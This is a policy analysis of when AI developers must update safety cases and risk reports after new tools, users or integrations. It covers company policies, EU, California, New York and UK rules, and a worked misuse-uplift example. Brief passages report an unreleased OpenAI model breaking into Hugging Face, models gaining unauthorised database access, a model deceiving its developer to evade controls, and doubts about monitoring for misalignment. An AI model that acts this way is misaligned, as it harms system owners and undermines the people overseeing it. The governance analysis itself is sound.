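In February 2026 Anthropic published two reports under different rules. The first covered the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6. When Anthropic launched Opus 4.5, it had promised a sabotage report for every future frontier model that was clearly more capable. It made this promise because it was finding it increasingly hard to rule out that its models had crossed a threshold for automating AI research, and the assessments had become more subjective than it liked. The release of a new model therefore triggered the report, although much of the report's argument concerned how people used the model.

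The second was the first risk report under version 3.0 of the policy. Anthropic says these reports assess risk across all its deployed models. Whether a model is in scope therefore depends only on whether it is deployed. A model that answers trivia in a chat window and a model that runs a company's payroll both count as deployed, so switching a model from one use to the other brings nothing new into scope.

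The April update on Claude Mythos Preview covers one model and excludes risks from external use. It includes a section on usage patterns, so someone who knows how the company uses the model today can check whether usage has changed. Of Anthropic's reports, this one comes closest to a safety case with a recorded baseline context, although it does not specify how much usage could change before the conclusion failed.

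The August report defines its scope by date as well as by models and deployments. It describes Anthropic's models and activities as of 15 July 2026. The date makes the baseline context much easier to identify, because a change on 16 July is plainly outside the report. Under the policy, a report with that coverage date had to be published by 14 August.

The gaps can add up to more than the six months in the policy. If the report appeared on 14 August 2026, the next one would be due by 14 February 2027, so a product change on 16 July 2026 might not appear in a risk report until about seven months later. Anthropic may include more recent information than the coverage date requires, but it doesn't promise that this information will be complete.

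In mid-August, according to Axios, Anthropic said that it would not have to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its 186-page report. This is only part of a good validity condition, because it covers the safeguards but not how widely the models are deployed or how much access users have. Anthropic could follow every safeguard and still give its models to many more people, with far more access, than it had in July.

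In October, 97 days after the coverage date, METR published its review of the report's section on misalignment. Its best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low as of July 2026. But METR thought the risk was low mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of the safeguards and alignment training. It described the report as "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Some examples Anthropic had withheld from the public version led METR to believe the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

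If METR is right, the conclusion depends mostly on inability, and tools, scaffolds and memory are the deployment changes most likely to weaken that part of the argument. Anthropic's promise about the months between reports mainly concerns safeguards, which METR found less convincing. The policy also covers rises in capability, but for public models only when Anthropic releases a new one. A much better scaffold for an old model could weaken the argument as much as a new model could, without requiring a new analysis.

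The review also shows that public readers can check little. Anyone who read only the published version would have thought better of the monitoring than METR did. Anthropic's policy gives outside reviewers a version with minimal redactions. But it requires a full external review only when a report has significant redactions and covers models that can automate AI research, or when Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, requests one.

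### The case for periodic reports

Developers have good reasons to prefer a periodic report on the whole company to a full reassessment at every change. The pilot report took six months, and a company that repeated that work for each new connector would either stop adding connectors or begin to treat the reports as a formality. Anthropic had already seen a milder version of this problem when its three-month schedule led teams to prioritize frequent evaluations over thorough ones.

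Anthropic introduced the coverage date for a similar reason. It wants risk reports to be more thorough than system cards and to stay applicable for several months, which is hard if the writers have to include whatever the company did in the last week. A fixed date lets them finish checking one version of the facts.

A company-wide report can also reveal risks that a review of a single product would miss. For example, two products may share a monitoring team that has enough staff for either one but not for both. Anthropic's policy requires an overall assessment as well as one for each type of threat, and allows the company to analyse similar models together. Each report must also include a review of whether decisions made since the last report to use in-scope models internally still seem reasonable. That would be hard for a reviewer who saw only one proposed change at a time.

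OpenAI says it can now release better models more often, so it wants quick tests that it can run for each deployment, with slower, deeper investigations from time to time to check that the quick tests are still reliable. This approach makes sense if the quick tests include the new product's tools and scaffold. If they examine only the model, they will miss changes to the tools and scaffold every time.

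These are good arguments against repeating the full analysis at every change, but much weaker ones against checking, before each important change, whether it breaks an assumption in the last report. If a company makes 40 notable changes to its products in six months and spends three hours checking each one, the checks take 120 hours, or about three weeks of one person's time. Even if four of the changes need a partial reassessment like an OpenAI addendum, the total is still small compared with a six-month project. The hours are invented, but the real figure would have to be many times larger before the time required became a good reason not to check.

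Periodic reports are also a poor defence against harm that happens quickly. Reviewing a decision four months later may improve the next one, but it can't undo a file theft or a payment.

Anthropic could fix much of this without giving up its schedule. It already publishes a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model. It could add a third trigger, borrowed from OpenAI, for when a change to an existing deployment means the last risk report no longer reasonably applies. It is also building some of the tools it would need to notice such changes in its internal use. Its policy sets a goal of reaching an "eyes on everything" state, in which the company keeps central logs of all critical AI development work and uses AI to search them for problems. Those logs could also show when an internal model had gained access that the last risk report did not mention. For public products,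 someone would still have to compare each launch with the report.

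## Triggers in AI law

Only the EU has rules that clearly treat a new tool, use or integration as a reason to update a frontier model's safety documentation. California and New York require new documentation for a new or "substantially modified" model, and each developer largely decides what counts as a substantial modification. The UK has no law on the subject.

### The EU Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, such as help with biological weapons, large cyberattacks and loss of human control. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary way to comply, and companies that don't sign it must show compliance another way. These risks are covered in the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of the Code. The independent experts who led the drafting assumed that only about 5 to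 15 companies would have models risky enough to need the chapter.

A signatory must give the Commission's AI Office a Model Report by the time it puts a model on the EU market. The report explains why the model's risks are acceptable and lists the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. These are validity conditions, like those in OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework. The signatory must also explain its assumptions about how people will use the model and build it into other systems, so at least part of the fixed-context premise should be in writing.

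The developer must update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the justification has been materially undermined. The Code gives five examples of such grounds:

- One of the conditions listed in the report has come true.
- The model's capabilities, tendencies or affordances have changed or will change materially, for instance through further training, additional tools or more computing power for each answer.
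- The model's use, or its integration into AI systems, has changed or will change materially.
- The model or a similar one has been involved in a serious incident or near miss.
- New developments suggest that the tests or the risk assessment were materially wrong.

Under the third example, a developer may have to update the report on a model that it hasn't touched.

The list does not include a weakening of safeguards, but this would still require an update if the justification relied on those safeguards, as it usually does for a model capable of serious harm. Elsewhere in the Code, a material loss of safeguard effectiveness is a reason to reassess the company's whole safety framework, which signatories must otherwise do every 12 months.

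The deadline depends on the kind of change. A developer that deliberately changes a model must finish a full risk assessment and update the report before putting the change on the market. It may reuse any part of the old assessment that still applies, so the work could resemble one of OpenAI's addenda. In other cases, the developer has "a reasonable amount of time" after it learns of the grounds for an update. It should normally give the AI Office the updated report within five business days of approving it.

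The deadline therefore depends on what counts as a change to a model. According to the Code's glossary, the same model can have many versions, including versions with different tools or safeguards. Adding a tool probably counts as a change to the model, but admitting a new group of customers probably doesn't, which would give the developer the looser deadline. This difference is hard to justify, because a company admits new customers just as deliberately as it adds a tool.

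Signatories must also send the AI Office an updated report on their most capable models at least every six months. They can skip this if they will release a more capable model within a month, if the model is at least as safe as one they have already assessed, or if its capabilities, tendencies and affordances haven't changed since the last report. The last exception doesn't mention use or integrations. A developer whose model had grown from ten thousand to ten million users could therefore argue that it didn't have to send the six-month update, although the general rule might already have required an update because of the growth. The AI Office could reply that an appendix lists the number of users under "Model affordances and other systemic risk sources", but the appendix doesn't specify which items on the list are affordances.

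Several other rules help a developer notice or prepare for changes. Signatories must monitor their models after release, including inside their own products, partly to find out whether a report needs updating. They must also run lighter tests at "trigger points" between full assessments. A company must justify its choice of trigger points, but it can define them by time or training compute rather than by user access or affordances, so they could miss a new product.

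The rules for testing are more demanding. The scaffold and tools used in tests must match the model's expected use, including any integrations the developer is planning or considering. A developer considering an email connector should therefore test the model with an equivalent before the first release. The developer must also leave a safety margin for later gains in capability and for safeguards that people might bypass or switch off, though the Code doesn't specify its size.

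### Modified models and enforcement

The AI Act treats a developer's changes to its own model differently from another company's changes. Under the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a developer's further work on its own model is normally part of the same model's life cycle, so the developer updates its documentation instead of starting again. Another company that modifies the model generally takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original.

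A customer who connects a model to an email server does no training, so doesn't become the model's provider. The original developer keeps its duties but may never learn about the connector. The Code requires the developer to document how the model is integrated into other systems only as far as it knows about the integration.

The duties have applied to newly released models since 2 August 2025. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that the Commission could not enforce them until a year later, when it could begin demanding information, accessing models or recalling them. By early December 2026 the Commission had held those powers for four months, which is little time to settle what "materially" and "a reasonable amount of time" mean in practice.

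### California's SB 53

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, ten times the EU's threshold for presuming that a model poses systemic risk. Most of the duties discussed here apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

A developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model or "a substantially modified version of an existing frontier model". The report gives the model's intended uses and any general restrictions on them. Large developers also include summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments. A system card can serve as the report. To "deploy" a model means to make it available to a third party, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate it.

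The California Legislature did not define "substantially modified". Each large developer has to publish a safety framework that describes how it decides when a model has changed enough to need a new report. A company could decide that a powerful new tool counts. But the law's rule for calculating the computing power behind a model gives fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as examples of "material modifications", and both change the model itself, so a company could reasonably argue that only changes to the weights count.

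A company might also later narrow its definition of a substantial change. It must publish any "material modification" to its framework, with a justification, within 30 days. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) notes that the law doesn't define this term either, so the company has to judge whether narrowing the definition counts as a material modification.

SB 53 makes large developers comply with the frameworks they publish, and California's Attorney General can seek a civil penalty if they don't. If a company's framework under SB 53 included a clause like the one on deployment conditions in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, that voluntary promise would become a legal duty. Legal enforcement makes good frameworks much more valuable but also gives companies a reason to keep them vague.

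The law deals with internal use separately, because a model that only the developer's own staff use has not been "deployed". Otherwise, the law could miss a long period of use. Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues note in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* that companies use their most advanced models internally for weeks or months before a possible release. Anthropic had Claude Mythos Preview available internally for at least six weeks before announcing it.

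Under SB 53, a large developer's framework must describe how the company reviews its risk assessments and safeguards when deciding whether to deploy a model or "use it extensively internally". The law doesn't define how much use is extensive. If a company approves a model for 50 researchers and later gives it to 5,000 engineers, the framework determines whether the expansion needs another review.

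The developer also sends California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. This is more frequent than the EU's six-month update. However, the duty to summarise assessments doesn't clearly require a new one when internal agents gain access to another system.

### The first year of SB 53

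*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, examines how California should put SB 53 into practice. It says that hypothetical risks became documented concerns during the law's first year, as models exploited unknown software vulnerabilities and gained unauthorised access to outside databases. It treats the law as a way to produce evidence for later policy. Companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, while government bodies check those disclosures.

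They list the level of detail in company frameworks among the choices California has to make at this early stage. That choice will strongly affect whether "substantially modified" works as a trigger. If the state accepts a statement that the company considers all relevant factors, outsiders can't tell when a new report is due. If it expects a list of changes that count as substantial, with examples, outsiders can compare the list with the company's latest launch.

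Singer and colleagues also want California to strengthen its system for evaluating models and make sure companies report enough about serious incidents. They call the law a critical first step. Some of them have an interest in how it develops, because one has since joined Anthropic and another has joined the Office of Emergency Services, which receives the companies' reports.

When an unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, SB 53's incident reporting rules did not cover it, according to Pho (2026) in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*. The law mostly defines a critical safety incident as one involving death, injury or harm on a catastrophic scale, though it also counts a model deceiving its developer to get around controls. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that OpenAI, which had opposed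 the law, asked California to strengthen it after the break-in.

The EU's rules are better suited to this kind of event because a serious incident or near miss involving a "similar model" can be a reason to update a Model Report. A break-in by an unreleased model could therefore lead a developer to revisit the safety argument for a related model that customers already use.

California will review the law's definitions every year, with the first review due by 1 January 2027. The California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page lists "frontier model" as the first definition to consider. The review would be a good opportunity to ask for a definition of "substantially modified", but the department's task is to recommend updates to existing definitions.

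### New York's RAISE Act

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act is now very similar to SB 53 because lawmakers replaced much of its original text with California's, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026) page gives its effective date as 1 January 2027, so the Act doesn't require anyone to update anything before then.

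The amended text, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, has the same rule on "substantially modified" models as California's law and also leaves developers to explain how they apply the term. It is stricter in a few ways. Large developers must describe "in detail" how they handle each topic in their frameworks, while California asks only how they "approach" it. They also need the regulator's agreement to report on internal use less often than every three months. A company that doesn't comply with its own framework risks a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

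New York has one update trigger that California lacks. A large developer must file a disclosure statement and renew it every two years, when ownership of the model changes, or when the information in it changes materially. The information listed in the law is the company's names, addresses, owners and contacts. A developer might therefore have to renew the statement after moving its New York office, but not after giving its model access to a million email inboxes.

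The regulator may be able to fix this. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, notes that a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services can make rules. Under the New York State Senate's text, the disclosure statement must contain all the information this office requires. If the office asked developers to list each model's tools and groups of users, a material change to that list would require a new statement. A court might object that this stretches a provision about company details, but it would be a simple way to create a deployment trigger without another law.

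### The UK committee's recommendations

The UK still relies on voluntary cooperation between companies and AISI. In November 2026, the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee identified ten gaps in the country's approach and made recommendations for each in *Guardrails for growth* (2026). The report calls for action on the lack of safety evidence before release and on weak controls over internal deployment, training and containment. Its recommendations are to the government, so they don't yet require any developer to write or update a safety document.

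### One change under each law

Suppose a developer has offered an AI assistant to engineers at large companies for a year. Without changing the model, the developer adds a connector that lets the assistant read and send company email, and opens the assistant to small businesses, most of which have no security staff.

Under the EU Code, both kinds of change can require an update. The connector is an additional tool and a new integration, and the small businesses may change how the model is used. The developer still has to judge whether the changes are material. If the model is good at hacking, an email connector could let it send convincing phishing messages from real accounts, and customers without security staff might not notice. In that case, the developer should finish the update before the launch. If the model has little ability to cause large-scale harm, the developer could reasonably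 conclude that its justification still holds.

In California, the developer wouldn't need a new transparency report if its own framework counts only changes to the weights as modifications. Opening the assistant to small businesses makes the model available to more third parties, but this alone doesn't make it a new or modified model. The old report could therefore stay online with an outdated list of intended uses. If the developer kept citing the old risk assessment, it might eventually break the law's ban on materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk, though the ban doesn't apply to good-faith statements that were reasonable at the time. From January, the answer in New York will be much the same.

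The answers differ if the developer makes the change internally, for example by connecting an unreleased model to its own staff's email and giving the finance department access. Under the EU Code, the company must keep assessing the model's risks throughout development, but it may not have a Model Report to update, since the first one is due when the model goes on the market. In California and New York, the company's framework must cover the decision to use a model extensively inside the company. The company again decides for itself whether giving the finance department access makes the use "extensive".

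These rules all cover very large harms. SB 53 and the RAISE Act define catastrophic risk as the risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. An assistant that forwarded a firm's confidential emails to a competitor could ruin the firm without coming near that threshold. Other laws, such as those on data protection, may apply, but they wouldn't require the developer to revisit its argument about catastrophic risk.

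| Law | Email connector | New class of users | Deadline | Does the rule depend on the model or its use? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice, for signatories | Update required if the change is material | Update required if the change in use is material | Probably before launch for the connector; a reasonable time for the users | Both |
| California's SB 53 | Left to the developer's framework | Silent, unless the framework covers it | Before or at deployment, if the model counts as substantially modified | Mainly the model; use matters for internal deployment |
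| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Left to the developer's framework | Silent, unless the framework or new state rules cover it | As in California | As in California |
| UK | No law | No law | None | Neither |

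## A worked example: an assistant that gains tools and users

Company rules and AI laws often depend on whether a change is "material" or "significant". A developer that can estimate its margin, even roughly, can calculate the answer, and others can check the calculation. The uplift model in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* is suited to this. It estimates how much extra harm novice attackers do in a year because an AI assistant is available to them.

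### How the uplift model works

The developer first estimates the harm that attackers would do without the assistant. Experts judge how many attempts novices make each year, how much harm a success does, how long attackers are willing to keep trying, and how likely they are to succeed after a given amount of work. An attempt counts only if the attacker spends more than two weeks on it. Averaging the chance of success over the time that attackers are willing to spend gives a single success rate, and then:

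annual harm = attempts per year × success rate × harm per success

Next, the developer repeats the calculation for an assistant with no safeguards. The number of attempts and the harm per success stay the same, but attackers get further in the same time, so the success rate rises. The evidence for this rise comes from tests of dangerous capabilities.

The developer then accounts for the safeguards, which slow attackers down. A red team tries to get the assistant to answer a set of harmful requests, and the developer measures how long this takes. Red team members who get caught keep their accounts, but the developer tells them when they would have been banned and adds the time needed to get new accounts, which a separate team measures. Suppose an attacker needs 100 answers and can use five a day, so the work takes 20 days. If getting around the safeguards takes another 40 days, the attacker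 has the same chance of success on day 60 as they would have had on day 20 with an unprotected assistant. Many attackers will have given up by then.

Uplift is the harm with the protected assistant minus the harm without any assistant. (The published formula for the harm without the assistant uses the success curve for the unprotected one. This is probably a misprint, because the definitions just above it include a separate curve for attackers with no assistant.)

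According to the example safety case, some of the model's assumptions are false, but developers can make all of them conservative. One assumption is that the number of attempts per year is fixed. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks et al., 2025) drops this assumption. It calculates risk from the number of attackers, the number of attempts each one makes, the chance of success and the damage, all of which AI can change. Across its nine scenarios, no single factor consistently explained most of the added risk.

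### Monitoring and response after release

The developer in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* releases the assistant only if its estimated uplift is below the limit, and afterwards puts the red team's latest results into the uplift model. Since the developer has a month to respond to a problem, the safety case has to show that risk will still be below the limit a month from now. If uplift could rise by 5 units in that month and the limit is 30, the developer has to act at 25.

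In the jailbreak simulation described earlier, which gave the developer three months before risk reached the limit, attackers start at random times. Those who are partway through an attempt when the safeguards fail keep their progress and continue at the speed the unprotected assistant allows. The simulation also assumes that the jailbreak doesn't prompt anyone new to try, which is doubtful if the jailbreak makes the news. The example includes a recommendation that developers practise their response before release.

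### A new tool or a new market

This example and its numbers are invented. A company sells an AI assistant, and its safety case covers novices who try to break into business networks. In the countries where the assistant is sold, novices make 1,000 serious attempts a year, and each success does 100 units of harm. Without the assistant, 0.10% of attempts would succeed, which is one a year, or 100 units of harm. The assistant would raise the rate to 0.20% without safeguards, but with them the rate is 0.12%, or 120 units of harm a year. The uplift is the difference, 20 units. The company accepts up to 30, so its margin is 10.

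The company then wants to let the assistant run code. It estimates that this would raise the success rate to 0.14%. Uplift would then be 40, so the company would have to reopen the safety case. The red team might not notice the change, because getting answers past the filter would be as hard as before, even though the answers would be more useful to an attacker.

Suppose instead that the company doesn't change the product but launches it in more countries, where novices already make another 1,000 attempts a year. Harm without the assistant is now 200 units and harm with it is 240, so uplift is again 40, even though all the old test results are still correct.

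The company could have worked out both limits in advance. With a margin of 10 units, the success rate can rise to 0.13%, or the number of attempts can rise to 1,500, but not both.

| Product | Attempts a year | Success rate without the assistant | Success rate with it | Uplift (limit 30) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline context | 1,000 | 0.10% | 0.12% | 20 |
| Code tool | 1,000 | 0.10% | 0.14% | 40 |
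| More countries | 2,000 | 0.10% | 0.12% | 40 |
| Code tool and more countries | 2,000 | 0.10% | 0.14% | 80 |

Each change adds 20 units by itself, but together they add 60 (last row), because the tool also helps the attackers in the new countries. If two teams each assessed one change and then added up their results, they would underestimate the total.

The figure for more countries is correct only if the extra 1,000 attempts would have happened anyway, an assumption that Murray and colleagues drop. If people make those attempts only because the assistant is available, all the resulting harm counts as uplift, and the uplift is 240 minus 100, or 140 units. Before a launch like this, the company should probably spend more time finding out whether the assistant will attract new attackers than refining its estimate of the success rate.

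### Small changes that add up

Now suppose that, instead of adding the code tool or entering new countries, the company adds web search in the first month, memory in the second and file uploads in the third. Each raises the success rate by 0.005 percentage points, or 5 units of uplift. The company reviews only changes that add more than 6 units, so all three go through without a review. Uplift rises from 20 to 25, then 30, then 35, which is over the limit.

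The mistake was to compare each change with the previous month's product. The total increase from the baseline context reaches 10 units with the second change, which exceeds the 6-unit screen. That would have triggered the review before memory was switched on, while uplift was still at 25.

Other regulators have dealt with this problem. The law firm Arnold & Porter (2016) described draft FDA guidance under which manufacturers would compare each changed medical device with the version the FDA had most recently cleared, and consider the cumulative effect of every change since then. A draft principle from the US nuclear regulator, the NRC (1997), similarly required both the proposed increases in risk and their cumulative effect to be small.

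The baseline context should therefore change only when the company approves a new safety case, not whenever a small change passes the screen. Even then, the 30-unit limit should stay the same.

The estimate of harm without the assistant can also change. Suppose rival companies' assistants improve until novices who don't use this one succeed 0.13% of the time. The code tool, at 0.14%, would then add only 10 units of uplift and pass easily, although attackers would be doing 140 units of harm a year. Every developer could make the same argument by pointing to the others' assistants. The company can guard against this by tracking total harm as well as uplift.

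### What happens after a trigger fires

Suppose a product team asks for permission to switch on the code tool, and the request triggers a review. The first job is an impact analysis, in which someone goes through the claims in the safety case and asks which of them relied on the assistant being unable to run code. If the company has modelled its case on *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, the analysis might find the following:

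- The estimated success rate no longer holds, because the assistant couldn't run code in the capability tests.
- The red team's harmful requests may no longer be representative, since attackers can now ask the assistant to run a program and fix it.
- The safeguards in the tests no longer match the product if the filter reads replies but not the programs that the assistant runs.
- The estimate of how much time a ban costs attackers still holds. The example says developers need to measure this only once for a given set of identity checks.
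- The estimated number of attempts still holds, unless the tool is likely to attract new attackers.

Meanwhile, the tool stays off. If it is already live, the company can restrict it to customers whose identity it has checked. If a tenth of the attackers can still reach the tool, uplift is 22 units (nine tenths of 20 plus a tenth of 40), which is within the limit. But the company can't assume that limiting the tool to a tenth of users limits it to a tenth of attackers, because attackers have a reason to seek out the accounts that have it.

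The company next re-evaluates only the three weakened claims. Testers repeat the capability tests with the code tool, and the red team attacks the filter with new requests. Suppose they confirm the rate of 0.14%. The company then extends the filter to check every program before it runs, and the rate in new tests is 0.125%. Uplift is 25, so the company can approve a revised safety case and release the tool.

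The company also has to revise its triggers, because the margin has shrunk from 10 units to 5. The number of attempts could grow by 50% before uplift reached the limit under the old safety case, but by only 20% under the new one. A trigger set at 1,400 attempts, which used to give an early warning, would now fire too late.

If the better filter had reduced the rate only to 0.132%, uplift would have been 32 and the company would have had to keep the tool restricted or withdraw it. The company might be tempted to raise the limit to 35 instead. There can be good reasons to change a limit, but a limit doesn't constrain a company that raises it as soon as a product fails to meet it.

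### What the reviews cost

The review of Google DeepMind's safety case took about four person-months of work, spread over three months. If a company made 20 changes a month and gave each one a review of the same size and length, it would need 80 full-time reviewers, and about 60 reviews would be under way at any time.

Four person-months is only a rough guide. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* notes that this figure covers a single round of comments, so a case that went through several rounds between the developer and the reviewers would take more work. A company's own staff might be faster, because they wouldn't have to work out from published documents what the system consists of. But even if they were four times as fast, the company would need 20 full-time reviewers.

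The usual solution is to sort changes into tiers, as the FDA (2017) does for medical devices in *Deciding When to Submit a 510(k) for a Software Change*. According to the National Law Review, a manufacturer that changes its software solely to strengthen cybersecurity only has to document its reasons. It has to apply for a new clearance if a change introduces a new risk of significant harm that the cleared device doesn't effectively mitigate.

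The company in the example could use three tiers. For most changes, someone checks the context record, writes down why the safety case still holds, and adds the estimated increase to the running total. This is enough if the change brings no new affordance, kind of data or group of users, and the total since the baseline stays within 6 units. A change that weakens a few identifiable claims gets a targeted re-evaluation. A full review is for a change that undermines the structure of the argument, such as a move from the company's own servers to a downloadable model. With invented but plausible workloads, and 20 eight-hour working days in a month, the costs are as follows:

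| Tier | Changes a month | Work on each change | Person-months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record only | 15 | 2 hours | 0.2 |
| Targeted re-evaluation | 4 | 10 working days | 2.0 |
| Full review | 1 | 4 person-months | 4.0 |
| Total | 20 | | 6.2 |

This is about a thirteenth of the effort of reviewing everything in full. Nearly two thirds of it goes on a single change, so a manager who wants to save money will look there first. Moving that change down a tier would save 3.5 person-months, while abolishing the bottom tier would save less than a week. Someone outside the product team should therefore decide which tier a change belongs in, and should occasionally recheck a few bottom-tier changes to see whether they belonged there.

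### When uncertainty is larger than the margin

A 6-unit screen is useful only if somebody can tell a 5-unit change from a 7-unit one. Even the code tool's 20-unit effect would be extremely hard to measure. A conventional trial would need about 510,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between success rates of 0.12% and 0.14%.

Real trials are much smaller. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete laboratory tasks similar to those needed to produce a virus. Half could use the internet and AI models without safety filters, and the rest could use only the internet. Four people (5.2%) in the AI group completed the core tasks, compared with five (6.6%) in the other group. When Hong and colleagues pooled the results from all the tasks, they estimated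 that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

Laboratory work is very different from breaking into networks, but that interval shows how imprecise such a trial can be. If it applied to the company's assistant, the best estimate of uplift would be 42 units, with an interval from −26 to 162. The company's limit of 30 and its estimate of 20 both lie well inside that range, so the company couldn't use a trial of this quality to determine whether its product was acceptable before it added the new tool, let alone after.

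The way researchers measure uplift can matter even more. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested novices on biology problems solvable at a computer. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without it, with an interval from 2.63 to 6.87, which doesn't overlap with Hong and colleagues' interval. The two results are compatible, since answering questions about laboratory work is easier than doing it. But a developer could make its assistant look nearly harmless or very dangerous by choosing between them. Zhang and colleagues also found that the models often did better alone than the novices using them. Uplift could therefore rise simply because users get better at working with the assistant.

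These measurements also go out of date. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues, November 2026) reanalysed what participants in the laboratory trial had done. For one task, the original study had counted 56 of the 60 people in the AI group who requested materials as having chosen the right ones. The new analysis found that only 29 had gone on to use the right materials and method, partly because the models had given them bad advice. Models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes, so a safety case that relied on the 2025 result would probably underestimate how much a current assistant can help a novice.

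Expert judgement doesn't remove the uncertainty. For one type of ransomware attack, Murray and colleagues compared estimates from nine cybersecurity experts with those from AI models simulating experts. The two groups' estimates of the increase in risk could differ more than tenfold. The groups disagreed far more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers to make decisions, but publish them so that experts can see where they disagree.

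The companion paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), recommends carrying the uncertainty in each input through to the result. Suppose that the number of attempts, the harm per success and the gap between the two success rates each have a 90% chance of lying between half and double the invented company's estimate. If the three are independent and log-normally distributed, uplift in the baseline context has a 90% chance of lying between about 6 and 66 units, and a 29% chance of exceeding the limit of 30. The code tool raises the chance of exceeding the limit to 65%.

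The company could require 90% confidence that uplift is below 30, but then its best estimate would have to be under 12, and the original product would fail this requirement. It could also make every assumption conservative. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* warns that this can lead to false alarms and unnecessary burdens on companies.

Comparing the uplift from two versions of a product is more reliable than estimating the total for either. If the code tool doubles the gap between the success rates, it doubles uplift, whatever the true number of attempts or the true harm per success. The company can express its screen as a proportion and reopen the safety case when all the changes since the baseline might together have raised uplift by more than 30%, or 6 units on a baseline of 20. It still needs separate evidence that the true baseline was not much higher than 20 units,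 such as 60.
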